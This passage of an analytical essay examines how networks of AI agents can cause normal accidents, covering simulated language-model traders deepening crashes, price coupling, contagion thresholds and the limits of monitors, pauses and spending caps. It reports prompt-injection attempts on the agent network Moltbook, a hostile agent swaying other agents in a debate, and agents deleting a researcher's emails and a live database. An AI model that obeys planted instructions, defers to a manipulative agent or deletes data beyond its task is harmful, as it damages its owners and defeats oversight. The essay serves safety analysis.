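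| write software | Minutes to hours | Usually, from an earlier version, but deleted data may be gone | Mixed |
| draft prescriptions or court filings | Until a pharmacist or lawyer signs | Yes, before the signature | Loose, if the person really checks |

Wang and Saxena scored seven fields on six properties, including speed, irreversibility and links to other actors. Only trading scored high on all six, and crypto came closest of the others. They relied on judgement, as Perrow did for his chart, but they published a reason for each score so that others can dispute each one.

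Agents that trade or move cryptocurrency therefore fit Perrow's most dangerous quadrant, particularly when many of them hold the same asset. Most business agents in use today fall outside it. For example, Pactum's purchasing agents negotiate with human suppliers on behalf of Walmart, which leaves plenty of slack. Much of that slack would disappear if the supplier also used an agent and both companies let the deal close automatically.

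### Shopping agents and substrate coupling

Agents can affect one another without communicating. Reid and colleagues call this substrate coupling, where the substrate is the shared medium in which agents operate, such as a network or a marketplace. One agent changes the medium and others respond to the change, whether or not they know that the first agent exists. Traders have always affected one another this way through the order book, and agents could bring the same kind of coupling to ordinary shopping.

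Reid and colleagues give the example of a market for insurance or household energy with a few sellers, where many people let an agent find the best deal. When one seller cuts its price slightly, thousands of agents switch to it at once, which they call "correlated decision-making". The coupling arises when the seller responds to the surge in demand by raising its price. The agents all see the new price and move to the next seller, which raises its price in turn.

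Whether prices settle down depends on how strongly customers respond to a price gap. Suppose there are two sellers, and every 1 per cent of customers who switch raises the price of the seller they join by 10 cents relative to the other. If customers shop around only occasionally, a $1 gap might lead 5 per cent of them to switch. This narrows the gap by 50 cents, and half as many people switch in the next round. If agents watch prices constantly and a $1 gap makes 25 per cent of customers switch, the relative price moves by $2.50, so the seller that was $1 cheaper is now $1.50 dearer. More customers then switch back, and the gap grows to $2.25 the other way, then to about $3.38. The gap shrinks over successive rounds if each $1 of it moves the relative price by less than $2, and grows if the move is larger.

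Each agent in this example finds its owner a better price, so testing it alone would reveal no fault. But the example has more slack than a stock market. Energy and insurance contracts often run for months, and switching can take days. Sellers can also hold a price while they see how many customers arrive. The cycle becomes dangerous only if sellers reprice automatically and customers can leave at any time.

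There is evidence that programs can affect one another through prices alone. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors, though the algorithms had no means of communicating. These were not language-model agents, and higher margins are not an accident in Perrow's sense, but drivers paid more because of an interaction that no station manager needed to arrange.

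Darius and colleagues use a similar term, "strong coupling", differently, to mean that agents are too close and too similar, and copy or trust one another even when the others are doing harm. Reid and colleagues report experiments in which a single persuasive but hostile agent joined a debate among AI agents, lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30 per cent of the group towards a false answer.

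Substrate coupling and strong coupling both differ from Perrow's tight coupling, which is a lack of slack. Substrate coupling is an indirect and often unmapped link, so it belongs with interactive complexity. Strong coupling is closer to a common-cause failure, since agents that check one another's work are poor safeguards if they share a weakness or defer to one another. A network could have both and still be safe in Perrow's sense if its actions took a week to go through.

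Electricity allows no such delay, because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. In a scenario by Darius and colleagues, trading agents in an automated power market read an optimistic weather forecast and buy. Other agents see the price rising and follow, trade news sites report the rise, and the first agents take the reports as a further reason to buy. Darius and colleagues chose the power grid because a failure there could cause blackouts as well as financial losses. They argue that the scenario could happen, but they did not simulate it.

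### Four hundred simulated traders

For their simulation, Wang and Saxena first asked three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to manage 300 shares in each of 108 situations, three times per situation. The situations differed in which share was held, its recent price change and whether the position was already losing money. Half included an unsourced headline that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

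After the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold everything. Without the headline, the models behaved differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases when the price had just dropped 6 per cent and its position was losing money. Gemini sometimes sold and sometimes bought when the price fell.

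The researchers then built a market for one stock worth $100 a share. Its ordinary investors buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. To imitate the crash of 2010, the researchers added a large seller who sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. The price has to fall by about $9.20 before the investors will buy shares that fast.

Into this market they put up to 800 agents with 300 shares each. Every agent decides once every four minutes, at staggered times, and buys or sells with the probabilities measured earlier. The most important assumption is that an agent that sells puts its whole position into a single order. The table gives the average depth of the fall with 400 agents:

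| Agents in the market | Fake headline | Ordinary large sale | Crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 using Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 using Gemini | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 400 using DeepSeek | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

DeepSeek's agents nearly doubled the size of the crash in the last column. They sold because they were losing money, their sales pushed the price down, and the lower price put other agents in the same position. This is the cycle seen in forced selling, but without borrowing, as with portfolio insurance in 1987. During the crash, DeepSeek's agents sold 66 per cent of their owners' shares at least 5 per cent below what the shares were worth.

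The fake headline did its damage through the timing of the agents' sales. The 400 agents own 120,000 shares in total, exactly the number sold by the seller in the middle column. That seller takes ten minutes and lowers the price by 2.6 per cent. The agents sell almost as many shares in four minutes, often several orders at a time.

Large falls became much more common as the number of agents grew. The headline caused a fall of 5 per cent or more in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 per cent with 150, 92 per cent with 200 and all runs with 300. A company that tested only a small number of such agents would probably conclude that they were safe, much as a densely linked banking system looks safe until a shock exceeds its spare cash.

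Wang and Saxena also changed one assumption at a time, which makes their study an unusually direct test of slack. These are the results for the 2010-sized crash with 400 agents:

| What changed | Depth of the fall |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek agents decide every 60 seconds | 35.9% |
| They decide every 120 seconds | 24.6% |
| They decide every 240 seconds, as before | 17.3% |
| Each has its own cycle, between 60 and 600 seconds | 13.3% |
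| Each splits its sale into four orders | 11.2% |
| The agents use a mixture of the three models | 12.8% |

Faster agents made the crash much deeper, because ordinary investors had less time to buy between waves of selling. Mixing models protects against a shock only if the models respond to it differently. It helped in this case because Luna does not sell when prices fall. It hardly helped against the fake headline, because all three models usually sell on bad news, and the headline still caused a crash in 92 per cent of runs with 200 agents.

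The figure of 17.3 per cent depends on several choices. The simulated share is thinly traded, and every agent owns it. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents for the headline to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1 per cent of the more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents that the American broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those accounts do not all hold the same share. The models gave only nine answers for each combination of headline, price change and position. When the researchers resampled these answers, most results for DeepSeek fell between 15.8 and 18.1 per cent. The agents mostly followed a table of these answers, but crashes were just as frequent when Luna made the decisions live after the headline.

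The difference between the models is a better reason for caution than the statistics. Luna added nothing to the crash, so the result describes how one model responded to a particular set of instructions, and a new version could behave differently. Luna's effect also depended on its instructions. The same crash deepened to 12.7 per cent when the researchers told some of its agents to act as momentum traders, who follow recent price moves, and gave others different styles.

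The simulation tests coupling but hardly tests complexity. Its agents are linked only through one price, and anyone who knew the selling rule could roughly predict the outcome. In Rushby's terms, the agents behave badly along a known link. A normal accident would need a less visible link, for example if agents sold one company's shares because other agents had run short of cash in an unrelated market.

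### Real cases

In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce explosions at the White House, and American shares lost $136 billion of value within minutes. Wang and Saxena attribute the fall to automated systems that reacted together to a single unverified headline. Those systems were simpler than today's agents, so the researchers showed the three models the same message with "Barack Obama" changed to "the President". DeepSeek sold in 99 per cent of cases and Gemini in 96 per cent, while Luna almost always held, usually on the grounds that the report needed confirmation. With the original name restored, Gemini sold in only 28 per cent of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the message a hoax. The lower rate apparently came from recognising the 2013 hoax, which would not help Gemini with a new one.

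False news can fool people too. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold everything when they read a version of that release.

The best-documented case involving many language-model agents in Reid and colleagues' report is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In a risk assessment, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in posts. A separate investigation found that anyone could edit any existing post, so a harmless post could become harmful after someone had checked it. The site claimed over 1.5 million agents, but researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of almost 90 agents each, so it had far fewer independent voices than agents.

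Moltbook shows that the channels for a cascade exist. But the attacks there were deliberate, and the count of attempts does not measure how many agents obeyed. Reid and colleagues also mention two well-known accidents that each involved a single agent. One agent deleted a Meta safety researcher's emails, and the other deleted a software company's live database. Both look like component failure accidents, since anyone can foresee what happens when a program with permission to delete data makes a mistake.

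Public records are a poor guide to how often agents fail together. Reid and colleagues note that the main databases of AI incidents include only harms that have become public, and that companies worried about their reputation rarely report failures they find and contain themselves. An accident involving agents from several companies would be even harder to record, because each company might see only a strange order or an unexpected message.

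## Would safeguards for networks of AI agents reduce accidents or add new ones?

A company that runs many AI agents can protect itself with automatic pauses, models that monitor other models, limits on spending and speed, human approval, or barriers between groups of agents. Like other safety layers, these can restore slack to a system but can also make it more complex.

| Safeguard | Effect on coupling | Effect on complexity |
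|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause | Looser for the paused agent, but a sudden shock to anyone who needs its service | Higher, because other firms rarely know what triggers it |
| Monitoring model | None, unless it can delay or block an action | Higher, especially if it shares data or a base model with the agent |
| Spending or rate limit | Looser, because damage builds up more slowly | Little, if the limit is simple and fixed |
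| Human approval before an action | Looser, if the person has time to check | Little |
| Separate segments | Looser between segments | Lower, if the walls cover every kind of link |

### Segments and the contagion threshold

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work out when walls between agents stop a fault from spreading. The two Federal Reserve researchers, writing in a personal capacity, treat a population of agents as a random network. A fault starts in one agent and crosses each link with probability q. If agents have c links on average, each faulty agent passes the fault to about β = cq others. This β is a branching ratio, like the one for price changes. Below 1, outbreaks stay small. Above 1, an outbreak can reach a fraction S of all agents, where

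S = 1 − e^(−βS)

At β = 2, S is about 80 per cent, and a fault that starts in a random agent has about an 80 per cent chance of spreading that far. Splitting the network into four equal groups with no links between them limits the outbreak to 80 per cent of one group, or 20 per cent of all agents. Sixteen groups limit it to 5 per cent. But this works only if the fault starts in one group. A bad update to a model that every group uses would start faults in every group at once.

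The walls also have to block messages. Suppose each agent shares tools or passwords with ten others and a fault crosses 8 per cent of these links. Each faulty agent then passes the fault to 0.8 others on average (β = 0.8), and the outbreak stays small. If each agent can also send messages to 20 others, and 2 per cent of recipients act on a harmful one, that adds 0.4. The total of 1.2 is above the threshold, and an outbreak can reach 31 per cent of the agents. A company that had checked only tools and passwords would have thought the network safe. Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent that acts on a bad message also spreads the fault through its tools. If it can only pass on the message, whether the outbreak stays small depends on the larger of the two numbers, 0.8, which is still below the threshold.

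Agents can also fail together without sharing a model or a fault. In another part of the analysis, each agent does an average of 0.15 units of harm on its own, plus a fraction λ of its peers' average harm. Average harm across the population is then 0.15/(1 − λ). If agents copy their peers more under stress, so that λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6, average harm rises from 0.17 to 0.38 across the whole population at once. Using a different model for each agent does not prevent this. Dividing agents into separate groups helps if stress hits the groups at different times, but a market-wide crisis would hit them all together.

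Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in λ a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed the crowd in at most 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for people. Nobody has tested whether the models follow the crowd more often under stress. All the parameters in Nagaraj and Lee's analysis are illustrative, so the analysis shows where a threshold would lie but not which side of it any real network is on.

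### Monitors with the same blind spot

Suppose an agent misreads a supplier's note as permission to pay an invoice. Three monitors that run on the same base model may well misread it the same way. If they do, the operator sees three approvals of a wrong payment and, after a few months of such agreement, may decide that people no longer need to check payments of this kind. Installing the monitors would then have removed the slack that human checks provided, as well as added parts to the system.

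This is the common-cause problem that limits backups in trading systems. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of r, averaging the readings of N monitors is as good as having

1/(r + (1 − r)/N)

independent ones. With r at 0.5, five monitors are worth 1.7 and a hundred are worth just under 2.

Adding monitors doesn't help catch some mistakes, because none of the monitors measures what went wrong. Suppose every monitor of a coding agent counts how often it deletes or overwrites files, but none records which files. If the agent switches from scratch files to the company's main code while working at the same rate, the counts don't change. Adding one monitor that records which files are affected would help more than adding fifty that only count changes.

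A safeguard can also hide evidence that another safeguard relies on. If a limit keeps blocking an agent's bad orders, the agent's positions look normal, and a monitor that checks only positions will miss the problem. Nagaraj and Lee therefore want monitors to record what agents attempt, before any block takes effect.

### The case for an imperfect check

A monitor does not have to be very accurate to be useful. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) objects to LabSafety Bench, a test whose creators judged current AI models unsafe for laboratories because none scored above 70 per cent at identifying hazards. If a researcher misses 20 per cent of hazards, an AI system misses 30 per cent, and their errors are independent, both miss only 6 per cent (0.2 × 0.3). Under the same assumption, the AI cuts a tired researcher's misses from 50 to 15 per cent. Radpour also cites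 a medical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent.

The example assumes that the researcher and the AI miss hazards independently, and Radpour warns that this assumption fails when people defer to the AI. But the argument can hold even with a good deal of deference. The AI in the example misses 30 per cent of hazards. If the researcher acts on every correct warning, the pair does worse than the researcher alone only when the researcher misses more than two-thirds of the hazards that the AI misses.

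The argument is weaker for networks of agents. Radpour expects people and AI to make different errors because people get tired and stop noticing familiar dangers, while AI does not. That reason does not apply when an AI monitor checks an AI agent. False alarms also matter more. A researcher who gets a needless warning loses a minute, but a monitor that automatically stops a payment system by mistake can cause trouble for everyone waiting for money.

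### Whether a pause comes in time

An automatic pause has to detect trouble and act before the damage is done. Nagaraj and Lee treat it as a control problem with partial information, in which monitors take noisy readings at intervals and see nothing in between. The average time to detect a fault is about

Δ × (½ + ln(1/α)/I)

where Δ is the time between readings, α is the tolerance for false alarms, and I measures how much each reading reveals about the fault.

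In the trading example, a monitor takes ten readings a second, with I at 0.2 and α at 0.001. Detection takes about 3.5 seconds, and the pause takes effect 0.05 seconds later. The agent's leverage would need 20 seconds to drift to its limit, so the pause comes in time. With a reading every 30 seconds, detection would take over 17 minutes. Raising α to 0.1 would cut the 3.5 seconds to 1.2, but false alarms would trigger the pause much more often.

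Staggering the monitors' checks shortens the longest time an agent goes unwatched. If ten monitors each check the agent once a minute, the longest gap is a minute when they all check at the same moment and six seconds when their checks are evenly spaced, although the average detection time hardly changes.

The effect of waiting for human approval depends on what has to wait. If a monitor raises an alarm and then waits for a person to confirm it, the person adds to the delay, and someone who needs a minute would miss the 20-second limit in the trading example. If the action itself has to wait for approval, the person can take that minute because nothing happens in the meantime.

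Some actions finish before any monitor can respond. If irreversible actions, such as sending a payment, occur at random at a rate Λ, the chance of at least one in a period T is 1 − e^(−ΛT). Nagaraj and Lee conclude that no monitoring or pausing can lower this chance. Their conclusion follows almost directly from their assumption that pausing an agent leaves Λ unchanged. That assumption is too strong for an agent that shows warning signs, because someone can stop it before it sends the payment. They are right, though, that mistakes without warning have to be dealt with beforehand. A company can remove the agent's permission to send payments, put a hard limit where payments leave the system, or make each payment wait an hour before it becomes final.

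A limit on each agent is not enough when there are many agents. If 1,000 agents may each spend $20,000, together they can spend $20 million on the same mistake.

### When agents pause together

A pause that protects one agent's owner can harm others if many agents pause at once, as trading firms did in the Flash Crash. Suppose ten agents check payments for other companies' agents. Each handles 70 requests an hour and pauses if it exceeds its safety limit of 100. Three pause because of a suspicious data feed. The other seven then get 100 requests each, which is just within their limits. If a fourth pauses, the remaining six get about 117 each, and they all pause too.

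The companies that rely on these checks now get no answers, and their own agents may be set to stop when a check fails. Restarting is also difficult. After an hour, 700 requests are waiting, and the ten agents can handle only 300 an hour beyond their normal work, so the backlog takes over two hours to clear. If all the companies resend their requests at once, the limits trip again.

Both rules in this example are sensible, but together they cause an accident that no single company would see in its own tests. A small change prevents most of it. If an agent that reaches its limit queues extra requests instead of pausing, the service slows down but stays available.

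People might notice such a spiral and override a rule. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, stresses in *Army of None* (2018) that high-reliability organisations depend on people who notice something odd during an operation and change the plan. People design and test a fully autonomous system but take no part while it runs, so it lacks the organisation that makes human operations reliable. After Tyler Capital lost its cable, its head of trading made the kind of judgement Scharre describes. Designers can give agents a rule for each problem they foresee. They can also tell agents to stop whenever unsure, which covers more problems but makes a mass pause more likely.

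### Slowing down automated selling

The most detailed comparison of safeguards concerns AI agents that manage savings for ordinary investors. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, calls these agents the agentic wealth layer and simulates them in a market of 20 large American shares. The simulation bases its underlying prices on real daily returns between 1990 and 2022, reshuffled in blocks of about 20 days to preserve runs of calm and turbulent days. In the main case, the agents hold 5 per cent of the market.

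Each agent has views about which shares will do well. Part of a view is personal to the client (h, set at 40 per cent of the variation), and the rest comes from the AI model. Of that remainder, a share ρ of 48 per cent is common to all models, an estimate from experiments with real ones. Kohli measures concentration among AI providers by H, the sum of their squared market shares. H was 0.66 in September 2026, when one chatbot had 80.5 per cent of worldwide use. However many clients there are, their views are then worth only

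1/((1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)) = 1/(0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66)) ≈ 2

independent investors. Even a very large number of equal providers would raise this only to 3.5.

Automatic rules apply in addition to the agents' views. Half the agents reduce their shareholdings when prices become volatile, and 30 per cent of agents halve theirs once the client has lost 15 per cent from the peak. Sales lower a price in proportion to the square root of the amount the market has not yet absorbed, so quadrupling that amount doubles the fall.

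Kohli looks at the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods, in which the agents' own trades lower the share index by at least 1.4 per cent. The figure is 0.6 per cent if they hold 1 per cent of the market and 2.2 per cent if they hold 15 per cent. It is about one and a half to two times as large as for older automated advisers with the same views that review each client once a month. The safeguards change it as follows:

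| Safeguard | Change in the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | None (margin of error 5 points) |
| Much more personal views | +6% |
| Strong random noise in each view | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Different settings for each client's selling rules | −52% |
| Cap on the agents' total trading on busy days | −35% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Diversifying the agents' views does not help because their views mostly lead them to move money from one share to another. The index falls when many agents sell everything at the same time, which the selling rules make them do. The combined safeguards cause clients no measurable loss. The cap on trading, a kind of circuit breaker, takes effect on 15 per cent of days if it is the only safeguard, but on less than 1 per cent if the selling is already staggered.

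The failure of diversification is partly built into the model, though, because an agent's selling rules stay the same whichever provider it uses. Mixing models did help in Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, where the language models themselves decided when to sell. Whether diversity helps therefore depends on whether language models or fixed rules make that decision. Kohli also finds that diversity limits the damage from a fault at one provider. If false bad news affects only one provider's agents, the index falls by about 1 per cent when that provider is dominant and by 0.2 per cent when it is one of ten equal providers.

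The best safeguard also depends on the rule the agents trade by. Varying the settings from agent to agent works well for those that sell when volatility rises, because with identical settings they all respond to the same number on the same day. Spreading out the trades works better for agents that sell after a loss.

No single firm has the information needed to cap total trading, so the firms would have to add up their clients' trades without revealing them. Kohli proposes that they share only a total with random noise added. With 10 million clients, the noise makes no difference. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it triggers the cap on an extra 23 per cent of days. Every firm would also rely on the shared total, so an error in it would make them all slow down, or all carry on trading, at the same time.

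In Kohli's simulation of the 2020 crash, agents holding 10 per cent of the market deepen a 40 per cent fall by another 8.6 percentage points. The combined safeguards reduce this extra fall to 2.5 points, but that estimate comes from only three runs and its margin of error is as large as the estimate. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents sell early and the market's lowest point is slightly higher than without them. The simulation moves in whole days, so it cannot test flash crashes. Its agents follow formulas and are not language models, and it has no arbitrageurs who might buy what the agents sell.

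### When to expect a new layer to help

A new monitor is worth adding if it catches mistakes that the existing checks miss. A monitor can score well overall and still miss many of these. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of the errors in a general test but only 40 per cent of those that the agent's own checks missed. It will stop 40 per cent of the accidents that would otherwise happen, and a less accurate monitor with different weaknesses might stop more. A company can measure this by keeping a collection of real errors that its agents failed to notice and testing each candidate monitor on them.

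The safety layer also has to act while the action can still be stopped, which means allowing enough time for the slowest step, often waiting for a person to respond. If there isn't enough time, delaying the action or removing the permission is better than adding another monitor.

Other people must be able to cope when the safety layer trips by mistake. They usually can when one agent in a hundred pauses, but not when the pause depends on a data feed shared by all hundred. The operator can test this by stopping a few agents on a quiet day and seeing what else stops, though a small test will not reveal a threshold like the one in the payment example. If all the agents might pause together, slowing them down is safer than switching them off. Kohli's results also suggest spreading out the agents' actions first, then adding a circuit breaker for the few days when that is not enough.
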